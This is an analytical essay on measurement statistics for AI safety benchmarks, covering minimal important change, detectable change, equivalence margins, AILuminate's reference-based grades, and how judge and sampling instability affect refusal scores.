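A one-point change can mean very different things at different pass rates. The table shows four improvements on a refusal benchmark. The failure ratio is the new failure rate divided by the old one.

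| Change in pass rate | Failures per 10,000 requests | Failure ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 9,900 to 9,800 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 50% to 51% | 5,000 to 4,900 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 67% to 70% | 3,300 to 3,000 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 98% to 99% | 200 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Going from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%, but both changes prevent 100 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. If the concern is the total number of harmful answers to a steady stream of similar requests, percentage points are the right measure, and a single MIC in points can apply across the whole scale.

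For a persistent attacker, a different measure is needed, the failure ratio, because it reflects how many attempts the attacker needs. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average against a model that refuses 98% of requests, and 100 against one that refuses 99%. Between refusal rates of 50% and 51%, the average hardly moves from two. A MIC might then be a doubling of the failure rate. With a MIC of four points, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 95% would count the same as a fall from 67% to 63%, although the first makes failures five times as common and the second increases them by only 12%.

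Log-odds behave like the failure ratio near the top of the scale, but they also magnify changes at the bottom. This magnification is misleading on a refusal benchmark, because a model that refuses 2% of harmful requests is hardly safer than one that refuses 1%. It may be right for a dangerous-capability benchmark, where a rise from 1% to 2% means the model succeeds twice as often.

Patients' thresholds also depend on their starting score. People with severe back pain have to improve by more points than people with mild pain before they consider the change important, according to studies that de Vet and colleagues cite. The hip and knee MICs likewise fall as the starting score rises. The direction of change also matters, since in one of the cited studies, cancer patients who reported getting worse had considerably larger changes in score than those who reported a comparable improvement.

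Part of the dependence on starting scores can be an artefact. *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)* (Terluin, Roos and colleagues, 2021) warns against studying this dependence by sorting patients by their baseline score. One reason for caution is regression to the mean. Some models with a high first score were lucky, and their scores tend to fall on the next test even if the models have not changed. A developer can avoid this by sorting models by their scores on one half of the items and measuring the change on the other half.

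With the failure ratio, an important change near the ceiling may be too small to detect. If each version is tested on a separate sample of items, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 items per version. The study of the pain score suggests defining importance instead as crossing a fixed level, such as going from moderate to mild pain. A developer could similarly require a failure rate below 1%. That rule needs no MIC, but to meet it with 95% confidence, a model would have to pass about 300 independent items without a failure.

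## Minimal important change without an external anchor

When researchers have no anchor, they often calculate the minimal important change (MIC) from the spread or measurement error of the scores. De Vet and colleagues call these methods distribution-based. The methods need no outside data, so a developer could apply them to any benchmark.

### Half a standard deviation and one SEM

One common rule sets the MIC at half a standard deviation (SD) of the scores. The case for it has three premises:

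1. Anchor-based MICs tend to be about that size. Norman and colleagues reviewed 38 studies with 62 effect sizes and found that, with few exceptions, the MICs were close to half an SD.
2. Human perception explains the pattern. People can distinguish differences of about one part in seven, which Norman and colleagues equate with roughly half an SD.
3. The smallest change that patients can notice is also the smallest that matters to them.

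A second rule sets the MIC at one standard error of measurement (SEM). Its supporters point out that the SEM varies less between populations than the SD, and that several anchor-based MICs were close to one SEM. The two rules give the same MIC when reliability is 0.75, because the SEM is then half an SD.

De Vet and colleagues reject the third premise. The limit of what people can distinguish marks what they can detect, and a patient may notice a change without finding it important. They also show that whether the MIC matches one SEM depends on how researchers define importance. In studies of heart disease, lung disease and asthma that counted "a little" or "somewhat" better as important, the MIC was close to one SEM. In studies of back, neck and leg problems that required a larger improvement, it was 2.3 or 2.6 SEMs. The two groups of studies also calculated the MIC differently, which may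 explain part of the gap.

Both rules make it hard or impossible to meet the COSMIN requirement that the smallest detectable change (SDC) be smaller than the MIC. The SDC is 2.77 SEMs, so no instrument can meet the requirement if the MIC is one SEM. If the MIC is half an SD, an instrument meets it only if its reliability exceeds about 0.97.

In *Designing and validating of a questionnaire measuring perceived self-care ability*, Jafari-golestan, Dalvandi and colleagues (2024) required the MIC of their questionnaire for stroke patients to exceed the SDC. They defined the MIC as half the SD of the changes between two tests. In stable patients, the SDC is 1.96 times that same SD, so the MIC is always about a quarter of the SDC and no data could meet the requirement.

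The premises have even less support on a safety benchmark. There is no collection of anchor-based MICs from which to find a typical size, and whether people can perceive a change doesn't matter, because an extra harmful answer does damage even if nobody notices that the failure rate has risen.

The SD also depends on which models the tester includes. On the sycophancy benchmark that Gringras used, half the SD of the five models' direct-call scores is 7.2 points. Without Llama 4, which is unusually sycophantic, it is 3.8 points. A five-point change would therefore count as important only if the tester left out Llama 4.

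As a benchmark saturates, the threshold shrinks towards zero. The table shows this for the 400-item refusal benchmark.

| Average pass rate | SD of true scores | SD of observed scores | Half an SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 10 points | 10.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 97% | 1 point | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0.35 points | 0.18 points |

One item is worth 0.25 points, so in the last row a single extra failure would count as an important change. A smaller MIC near the ceiling may be justified, for example if a doubling of the failure rate matters. But half an SD shrinks because the models' scores have become more alike, which doesn't affect how much harm an extra failure does.

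The SEM doesn't depend on the other models, but it does depend on the length of the benchmark. At a pass rate of 67%, one SEM is 2.35 points on 400 items and 0.74 points on 4,000. A developer who used a longer benchmark would therefore count smaller changes as important, only because the benchmark measured them more precisely.

Both rules have an advantage over informal judgement because two analysts with the same data will get the same threshold, and a developer can't adjust the formula to suit a result. This doesn't show that the rules measure importance, since the SDC has the same advantage and doesn't measure it.

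### Working back from a decision

A developer can instead start from the amount of harm that would change a decision. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmful requests a month, and the developer would hold back an update that led to more than 2,000 extra harmful answers a month. Dividing 2,000 by a million gives a MIC of 0.2 percentage points, if the benchmark's items are representative of real requests.

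At a failure rate of 1%, the 400-item benchmark cannot reliably detect so small a change, because its SDC is about 1.4 points, seven times the MIC. The table also includes the sizes of two versions of AILuminate, MLCommons' hazard benchmark, as given in its *Technical Users*. The figures assume independent items, a perfect judge and separate samples for the two versions.

| Items per version | SDC at a 1% failure rate |
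|---|---|
| 400 (running example) | 1.4 points |
| 1,200 (AILuminate demo test) | 0.8 points |
| 12,000 (AILuminate official test) | 0.25 points |
| 19,000 | 0.2 points |

Even the official AILuminate test has slightly too few items to reach an SDC of 0.2 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would require about 43,000 items per version. Testing both versions on the same items and pairing the results considerably reduces the number needed. If 0.4% of the items newly fail and 0.2% newly pass, about 5,800 items are enough for an SDC of 0.2 points.

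Using harder items also reduces the number of items needed. If a model fails benchmark items twice as often as real requests, and both rates rise in proportion, the MIC on the benchmark is 0.4 points and about 9,400 unpaired items are enough.

The number of harmful requests and the relationship between benchmark failures and failures in use are matters of fact, though hard to establish. The other inputs are judgements. The tolerance of 2,000 is the point at which releasing the update and holding it back would be equally good, so it depends on how much the developer values the update's benefits. Someone also has to decide which requests count as harmful and whether all harmful answers count equally.

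Different developers will therefore reach different MICs for the same benchmark. A developer that receives 50,000 harmful requests a month and has the same tolerance would set the MIC at four points, which is easy to detect with 400 items. One that receives 10,000 requests about biological weapons and tolerates two extra answers would set it at 0.02 points. At a failure rate of 1%, detecting that change would take about 1.9 million items, so the developer would have to control the risk by other means, such as filtering requests.

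A developer with a short benchmark may be tempted to raise the MIC until the benchmark can detect it. In the first example, that would mean accepting 14,000 extra harmful answers a month because the benchmark is too short to detect fewer.

A threshold can also apply directly to an outcome. Anthropic's threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration of AI research is based on the pace of research rather than a benchmark score, so it remains meaningful when a benchmark saturates. But applying it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without the AI, and the choice of a factor of two is a judgement.

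People can argue about the choice of 2,000 extra harmful answers, unlike the choice of half an SD, though both may look equally arbitrary. A regulator can ask why the developer would accept 2,000 and not 200, and can see that the stricter figure would cut the MIC to 0.02 points.

### Equivalence margins

Sometimes a developer wants to show that safety has stayed the same, for example after compressing a model. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show this, because a small test will miss even large changes. The usual method is the procedure of two one-sided tests (TOST):

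1. Before seeing the data, choose an equivalence margin, Δ.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is +Δ or higher.
4. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, conclude that the difference lies within the margin.

The two one-sided tests are equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate on its own side.

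In the running example, version 2 gained three points and 10% of the items changed. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the gain is not quite detectable. The 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6, so the data don't show equivalence within two points either, and the result is inconclusive. Even if the two scores had been identical, the 90% interval would have been about ±2.6 points, which is too wide to show equivalence within two points. Showing that would have taken about 680 items.

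Gringras chose an equivalence margin of two points before collecting data on scaffolds. Both ReAct and the multi-agent set-up were equivalent to direct calls when averaged over all models and benchmarks. ReAct lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points, a statistically significant drop that was still within the margin.

Some effects on individual benchmarks were larger than the averages. The multi-agent set-up lowered scores on the bias benchmark BBQ by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1. Of the 12 comparisons, each of one scaffold on one benchmark, only four were equivalent within two points. Based on the published intervals, one would be equivalent within one point, five within three points and six within five points.

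Gringras justifies the margin as the smallest difference that "could plausibly affect a deployment decision" and notes that it is smaller than the spread between models on any of the benchmarks. Gringras acknowledges that two points mean different things at different baselines, but doesn't identify the decision or estimate the harm from a two-point change. For the chatbot with a million harmful requests a month, a two-point margin would allow up to 20,000 extra harmful answers a month, ten times the developer's tolerance.

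*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of five points to treat two models as equivalent. In the study, 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions by comparing each answer with an expert's. Ten of the questions were about safety and ethics. Eight models deviated from the expert answers by 77.6% to 80.5%, and the other two by 47.0% and 49.4%. All 28 pairs among the eight were equivalent within five points, and 24 within three.

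The team justifies the five-point margin as small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points between the two groups of models. They call the margin prespecified, but this justification relies on gaps that the study itself measured. The range is also inaccurate, since the paper reports a gap of only 19.2 points on professional knowledge. More fundamentally, the argument depends on which models were included, as half an SD does. If the team had left out the two best models, there would have been no gap to compare with, but the importance of a five-point difference between the others would not have changed.

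The reported counts also don't fit the test that Aledhari and colleagues describe, which treats the scores of the two models being compared as separate samples. Given their published confidence intervals, that test could not show equivalence within three points even for two models with identical averages. A paired test fits the counts much better, because the eight models' scores on individual questions are strongly correlated.

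Neither study derived its margin from consequences, but a developer could do so by using the 0.2 points from the chatbot example. At a failure rate of 1%, with no true change and no pairing, the test would then need about 42,000 items per version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A developer who only needs to rule out a deterioration can run just one of the two tests, known as a non-inferiority test.

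Even an unexplained margin has some value if the researcher fixes it in advance, because nobody can then widen it to get the desired result. Publishing the interval also lets readers apply their own margin, as the counts for Gringras's study show.

### AILuminate's reference model

MLCommons judges a system's safety by comparing it with existing models. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper on version 1.0, the official test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the benchmark's standard. MLCommons divides this by a reference system's score and converts the ratio into a grade. The last column gives the resulting ranges for a reference score of 2%.

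| Grade | Rule | Violating answers if the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1%, whatever the reference scores | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference score | up to 1% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference score | 6% or more |

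The reference combines the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the worse of their two scores, both overall and in each hazard category. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn a grade of Good or better.

The grades are cut-offs, not a MIC. A system at 2.9% drops from Good to Fair if its score rises by 0.1 percentage points, while one at 1.1% can rise by 1.8 points and keep its grade. Grades for single hazards are also affected by chance because the samples are small. If two systems each violate the standard on 2% of prompts and answer separate samples of 1,000, chance alone will put one outside the Good range, with the other as the reference, about one time in eight. With all 12,000 prompts, this would almost never happen.

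Errors by the automatic evaluator are a larger problem. MLCommons tuned it to miss few violations, and as a result it flags many acceptable answers. *AILuminate* states that the reference scores have the same bias, which substantially reduces its effect on grades. However, shared false alarms don't cancel in a ratio; they move every system's ratio to the reference closer to 1. Suppose that a system truly violates the standard on 0.5% of prompts and the reference on 1%, which earns a grade of Very Good. If the evaluator also flags 1% of acceptable answers, the measured scores are about 1.5% and 2%, and the grade falls to Good. A system with three times the reference's true rate would move from Poor to Fair.

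MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. A system can be competitive with the others available and still cause more harm than people are willing to tolerate. The documents don't derive the multiples of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from any estimate of harm. MLCommons also states that a good grade shows relative safety, not freedom from risk.

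The meaning of a grade changes as the reference ages. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, its version 1.0 results for English, MLCommons graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9b as Very Good and GPT-4o as Good. All three models date from 2024. In the French results, published under the same title, MLCommons graded Gemma 2 9b as only Good, so a grade doesn't carry over from one set of prompts and reference scores to another.

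If MLCommons keeps an old reference while other systems improve, grades drift upwards. With a reference score of 2%, a system at 0.9% remains Very Good even if most competitors have reached 0.3%. If MLCommons replaces the reference, an unchanged system can drop to a lower grade. A system at 1.8% is Good against a reference of 2% but Fair against one of 1%. *AILuminate* anticipates that the reference will improve over time and raise expectations.

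MLCommons ties each official score to a release of the benchmark. Developers who publish results from a superseded release must label them "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". This rule discourages buyers from relying on outdated grades, but it doesn't make grades from different releases comparable. Detecting a change in a system requires raw percentages from the same prompts and evaluator. MLCommons could also rerun the old reference models, whose weights are available, on each new release and publish both ratios, so that readers could distinguish a change in the system from a change in the standard.

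Even with an up-to-date reference, the grade depends only on how often a system violates the standard. A highly capable system with the same violation rate as a model with nine billion parameters gets the same grade, although its harmful answers may be far more useful to an attacker.

Comparing a system with a reference model makes most sense for someone choosing between the two, because the reference is then a real alternative and not an arbitrary standard. A company that could use one of the reference models learns from the comparison whether another system would expose its users to more violations. The comparison is much less informative for a regulator deciding whether either system is safe enough.

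### Structured expert judgement

These approaches can give very different values. At a failure rate of 1% on the 400-item benchmark, one SEM is 0.5 points, the MIC from the chatbot example is 0.2 points, and Gringras's margin would be 2 points. Someone has to choose between them or set the inputs, and a structured panel can make that choice more openly than a single analyst.

The panel could use a Delphi study, like the one behind the COSMIN definitions, or Roger Cooke's classical model, which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who answer accurately. This check works for factual inputs, such as the number of harmful requests a chatbot will receive, but not for the tolerance, because there is no known answer to how many extra harmful answers are acceptable.

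A developer should therefore separate the two kinds of question. Technical experts can estimate how benchmark failures relate to harm in use, but they have no special authority to decide how much harm other people should bear. Health research shows that the choice of judge matters. De Vet and colleagues note that clinicians and patients may disagree about how important a change is, and they cite a study of arthritis patients in which five anchors gave different MICs. They also cite Hays and colleagues, who recommend reporting a reasoned range instead of one fixed value.

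Suppose that five panellists set the tolerance for the chatbot at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 extra harmful answers a month. The median gives the same MIC as before, 0.2 points, but publishing only the median would hide a fortyfold disagreement, because the individual values range from 0.05 to 2 points. Detecting a change of 0.05 points would take about 300,000 unpaired items, compared with about 190 for a change of 2 points.

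A panel's disagreement can guide the decision even though the panel can't prove that any of these tolerances is correct. If the confidence interval for an update's rise in failures runs from 2.1 to 2.9 points, every panellist would consider the rise important. If the interval lies entirely below 0.05 points, none of them would object. If it runs from 0.6 to 0.9 points, four of the five would hold the update back and one would release it, and a longer benchmark would not resolve the disagreement.

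## The effect of unstable outputs on each measure

A language model can refuse a harmful request in one run and comply in the next, and a judge can pass a response and then fail the same response. This variation comes from random sampling, the judge, the hardware and software that run the model, the test settings, and changes a provider makes to its hosted service. Repeating the test reduces the effect of only some of these sources.

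### Random sampling

A model normally draws each word fragment at random, and more probable fragments come up more often. Its temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable fragment. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws so that a tester can repeat them.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A language-model judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. The table shows the share that did so over five runs in which only the seed varied.

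| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The seed should make no difference at temperature 0. Larsen suggests that the remaining changes may come from rounding in the graphics processors, but an inconsistent judge could also produce them.

These percentages include changes from refusal to partial compliance, not only to full compliance. They also depend on the judge. For Llama, 32% of prompts changed label under one judge and 27% under another. Extra runs can raise but not lower the number of prompts with more than one label, so a figure from 20 runs is not comparable with one from five.

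Llama's responses to copyright requests were by far the least stable. On 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, whereas none of the 15 self-harm prompts were that unstable. If the same pattern holds on HarmBench, the quarter of its items that ask for copyrighted text would contribute much of the variation in its total.

### A judge that disagrees with itself

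Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program doesn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1.0 applies. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, verdicts from 20 identical runs disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict even when Tamba restricted the judge to its most probable token at each step. Since these items were borderline, the result does not show how often verdicts change across a whole benchmark.

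How often a judge's grades change on identical text seems to depend on the task. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, a judge at temperature 0 graded the same 100 replies four times for usability and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. Going by those four results, two scores would have to differ by about 13 points to exceed the judge's own noise. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of models that handle images, reports much steadier judging. Three gradings of the same outputs varied little compared with the gaps between models. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that five runs at temperature 0 gave identical marks on 89% to 93% of curriculum questions but on none of the essays.

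Averaging can produce a stable ranking even when individual scores are unstable. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that raising a judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of five scores for the same response from 0.07 to 1.01. The correlation between the average scores and the responses' known levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. However, the responses came from three widely separated levels, so their order was easy to preserve.

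Testers are also losing the option to set the temperature to 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), the GPT-5 models used as graders required a temperature of at least 1. GPT-5 gave only 3 of 23 students the same total score in all five gradings, compared with 15 of 23 for GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeat ratings, depending on the judge.

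### Serving conditions

Providers process requests in batches. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Occasionally this makes a different word fragment the most probable one, so the response can change even at temperature 0.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts under different batch conditions on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. An automatic scorer reported a changed label on 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of capability comparisons. One reviewer then read 63 responses with apparent changes and found that 17 had changed. The rest were errors by the scorer, which could mistake a reworded refusal for a change, for example. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, or less than one item on a 400-item benchmark. Because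 the reviewer read only the apparent changes, the correction could only lower the rate.

In a larger comparison of 15 models, the share of labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and safety labels changed no more often than capability labels. Kadadekar relied on automatic scoring for this comparison. If the same proportion of these changes were false, the highest true rate would be about 0.65%, or fewer than three items in 400.

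Many of these changes seem to happen because the arithmetic varies with batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. With the standard serving software, 22 labels changed, while none changed in a mode that does the arithmetic identically for every batch size. The experiment covers only small models in one set-up, and larger models spread over many processors may behave differently.

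### Test settings

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. On XSTest, the three models could rank in any of the six possible orders, depending on the settings. On TruthfulQA, one pair of models ranked in its less common order in 48% of the settings.

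The scoring method accounts for some of the reversals. One method scores the answer the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. Li and colleagues found no reversals on TruthfulQA when they used only the probabilities, but they found the less common order in up to 36% of the settings when they used only the written answers.

They also ran one of the models through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by about 22 points on TruthfulQA and 23 on BBQ, but each package drew its own sample of items, and the packages scored different kinds of answer.

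The reversal counts do not reflect the size of the differences between scores. Two models with nearly equal scores can swap places in half of the settings even when the difference between them is too small to detect in any setting. The study therefore shows that the ranking of these models depends on the settings, but not that every reversal exceeds measurement error. Keeping a setting fixed adds no noise to a comparison between two versions, but it limits the conclusion to that setting, as testing in a single scaffold does.

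### Changes behind an API

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that a name such as "latest" can start to refer to new weights, a different system prompt or another safety filter, but it gives no measurements. The mislabelled Gemini responses in Gringras's study are one case, but there seems to be no published estimate of how often such substitutions happen.

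*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) provides the closest evidence. The study sent 70 prompts to each of several hosted models, five times on each of two consecutive days, and requested temperature 0 wherever the service accepted it. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and still changed some of its labels. A changed answer from a hosted model is therefore not enough to show that the provider has replaced the model.

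### Error or disposition

Test-retest reliability assumes a stable subject. If a patient scores 40 on Monday and 43 on Thursday but the knee has not changed, health researchers treat the three-point difference as error. A model with fixed weights is also stable, but its variation between runs is part of what the tester needs to measure. If it gives instructions for making a bomb once in 20 tries, that response can do harm whatever the other 19 contain. Treating that response as noise in a safe model's score would miss the model's unsafe disposition.

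The COSMIN definition of a "true" score, the average over endless repetitions, can accommodate a model's disposition to fail a request 5% of the time. The model's true score on that request would be a 95% pass rate. The error is the difference between this average and the result of a single run, which can only be 0% or 100%.

A majority vote removes a model's occasional tendency to comply from the score. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt because a single response matches the majority label of the 20 runs only 92.4% of the time. By that standard, a model that complies once in 20 runs is labeled as refusing, and its one harmful answer counts as a sampling error.

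Whether variation is error depends on its source. A judge's inconsistency is error, because the response and the harm it could do stay the same. Users also encounter variation from sampling and batching, so it is part of the deployed system's behaviour. If the provider swaps the model, the tester is measuring a different system.

### The average rate and the chance of any failure

A request with a 5% failure rate passes a single run 95% of the time, but it fails at least once in 20 independent runs about 64% of the time. In general, if p is the failure rate and k is the number of tries,

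chance of any failure = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's average failure rate on a benchmark doesn't determine this chance. The three invented models in the table each fail 5% of the time on average over 400 items.

| Pattern of failures | Items with a failure in 20 runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every item fails 5% of the time | 64% | 1.1 points |
| Half of the items fail 10% of the time | 44% | 1.1 points |
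| 20 items always fail and the rest never do | 5% | 0 |

Someone who picks a request at random and asks it once faces the same risk with all three models. An attacker who can try each request 20 times gets an answer to most requests from the first model but to only one in 20 from the third. The third model's score never varies between runs, so it would appear perfectly repeatable in a test-retest study. That repeatability comes from how the model fails and is weak evidence of the benchmark's quality.

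In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly ran 90 prompts derived from AIR-Bench. The method, APST, adapts stress testing from reliability engineering. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, two of the four models scored close to the maximum of 1: Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time.

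The number of runs alone cannot explain the gap between the three-run and 100-run scores, because both averages estimate the same quantity. Broadwater concludes from this gap that shallow testing hides differences in reliability. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since a response that neither refuses nor gives harmful content earns half a point in the three-run test but counts as a full failure in the 100-run test. Applying the half-point rule to the 100-run results gives scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, which by a rough calculation are still at least four standard errors below the three-run scores. Something other than the number of runs and the half-point rule probably differed between the two tests.

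The gap between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful responses count, Gemma fails 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS (5.4% against 1.3%). Adding responses without an explicit refusal raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish, which only GPT-OSS produced, lowers it to 2.5.

The share of prompts without any observed failure fell for all four models when the prompts were run more times. This is expected, because each additional run is another chance to fail. Testers who report this share therefore have to state the number of runs, and they can compare two models on it only if both had the same number.

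### Repetition and the smallest detectable change

Suppose version 1 in the running example always passes 228 of the 400 items, always fails 92 and passes the other 80 half the time. Its average pass rate is 67%. Version 2 has the same 80 unstable items, but it always passes 26 of the items version 1 always failed and always fails 14 that version 1 always passed. The true gain on the 400 items is three percentage points. The smallest detectable change (SDC) depends on whether the tester is drawing a conclusion about these 400 items or about similar requests in general.

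| Runs of each version | SDC for these 400 items | SDC for similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.1 points |

With ten runs, the tester can be confident that version 2 does better on these 400 items, but not that it would do better on another 400. Further runs on the same items barely reduce that second uncertainty.

Repetition doesn't remove a judge's systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that most of its judges were highly repeatable yet wrong in a direction specific to each judge, so that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". An SDC calculated from reruns with such a judge would be misleadingly small.

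### Items that only look too easy or too hard

A single run can hide weaknesses that repeated runs would reveal. If a model refuses each of 400 harmful requests 99.5% of the time, about one run in seven gives a perfect score, which makes the benchmark look saturated. Over 20 runs, however, the model will fail about 38 of the items, roughly a tenth, at least once.

Repeated runs can therefore restore some of a benchmark's ability to show change near the ceiling. If this model were compared with one that refuses 99% of the time, a single run of each would typically produce two failures and four, too small a difference to detect. Twenty runs of each would produce about 40 and 80, a clearly detectable difference for these items. This works only if failures are spread over many items and vary between runs. If one model always fails the same two items and the other the same four, 20 runs provide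 no more information about the difference than one.

Single runs can also make informative items look useless. If five models each have a 50% chance of passing each of 80 items, then in one run of each model, about five items will by chance have the same result for all five models. A tester who drops items that don't distinguish between models would remove them. Cacioli excluded items at the floor and ceiling, but this error was less likely there because each model had answered every item ten times.

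### Controls for a known change

In a test of responsiveness, a tester who doesn't rerun the original model can't tell how many items changed because of the alteration. In Larsen's results for Qwen 3 at temperature 0, 12% of prompts changed label over five runs, so two of those runs chosen at random would differ on average on at least about 5% of prompts, or roughly 20 items in 400. If a compressed version of the model also differed from the original on 20 items, the tester would have no evidence that compression had any effect.

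The control runs have to go through the same process as the altered model's runs, with new responses, the same judge and the same batch settings. They should also take place in the same period. If the tester ran the original model in March and the altered model in June, a change in the hosted judge between those months would look like an effect of the alteration.

### Important changes in rare failures

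A minimal important change (MIC) set for the average failure rate can miss the change that matters most to an attacker. Suppose an update moves a model from the third row of the earlier table to the first. The average failure rate stays at 5%, so no MIC for that average could detect the update, but an attacker with 20 tries per request would now succeed on 64% of requests instead of 5%.

The same problem arises when failures are very rare. A rise in the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.1% is only 0.09 points, less than half the MIC of 0.2 points in the chatbot example. But it raises the chance that someone making 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once from about 10% to 63%. A developer concerned about such attackers could set a second MIC for the chance of at least one failure in k attempts, where k should reflect how many attempts a person can make before the provider blocks the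 account.

An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1% requires roughly 11,000 responses per version, or about 27 runs of a 400-item benchmark, and the conclusion would apply only to those items. Broadwater also cautions that repeated responses may not be independent, which would make the uncertainty greater than the formula gives.

### Breaks in the comparison

An SDC calculated from one judge and one model doesn't account for a change of judge or endpoint between two tests. If a new judge fails 5% of the responses that the old one passed, a model's pass rate drops from 67% to about 64% even though the model hasn't changed. More runs would estimate this drop more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

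Keeping the judge fixed prevents that problem, but a judge that worked well on version 1 may still misread version 2 if the new version writes longer or more hedged refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels, warns that the usual validation ignores differences in style between the models being judged. The tester therefore needs to check the fixed judge against human labels for each new version.

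### A design that separates the sources

The smallest adequate design uses the old version, the new version and a reference model whose weights the tester holds and never changes:

1. Run all three models several times on the same items, in random order and within the same period. Save every response.
2. Judge every response with one fixed version of the judge, then judge a sample of the same responses again.
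3. Have people check a sample of verdicts for each model. The sample should include items whose verdict changed and items whose verdict didn't.
4. Record the exact model names, dates, prompts, temperature, scoring rules, and software and judge versions. For a model that the tester hosts, record the batch settings too.
5. In the next round, rerun the reference model and the old version, and judge some of the saved responses again.

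Each comparison then points to a different source of variation. A difference counts only if it exceeds the noise in the relevant repeat runs or judgements.

| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| The same responses, judged twice in one round | An inconsistent judge |
| Saved responses, judged in two rounds | A change in the judge |
| Two runs of the reference model in one round | Sampling, serving and judge noise combined |
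| The reference model in two rounds, with a stable judge | A change in the test set-up |
| The old version in two rounds, with a stable judge and reference model | A change behind the API |
| The old and new versions in one round | A difference between the versions |

The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to measure. In the example with 80 unstable items, five runs of each version lower the SDC for similar requests from 4.4 to 3.4 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 3.1. Five runs are too few to detect rare failures, because a request with a 5% failure rate has only a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) judged a small set of questions 50 times and drew smaller subsets to find how many repeats a stable majority needs. A tester can use the same method to choose the number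 of repeat judgements, but should still report the split of verdicts, since the majority hides it.

Five runs of three models on 400 items produce 6,000 responses. At the prices in Broadwater's illustration, generating and judging them once would cost about 50 cents, although large reasoning models would cost far more. The human checks are likely to be the main expense.

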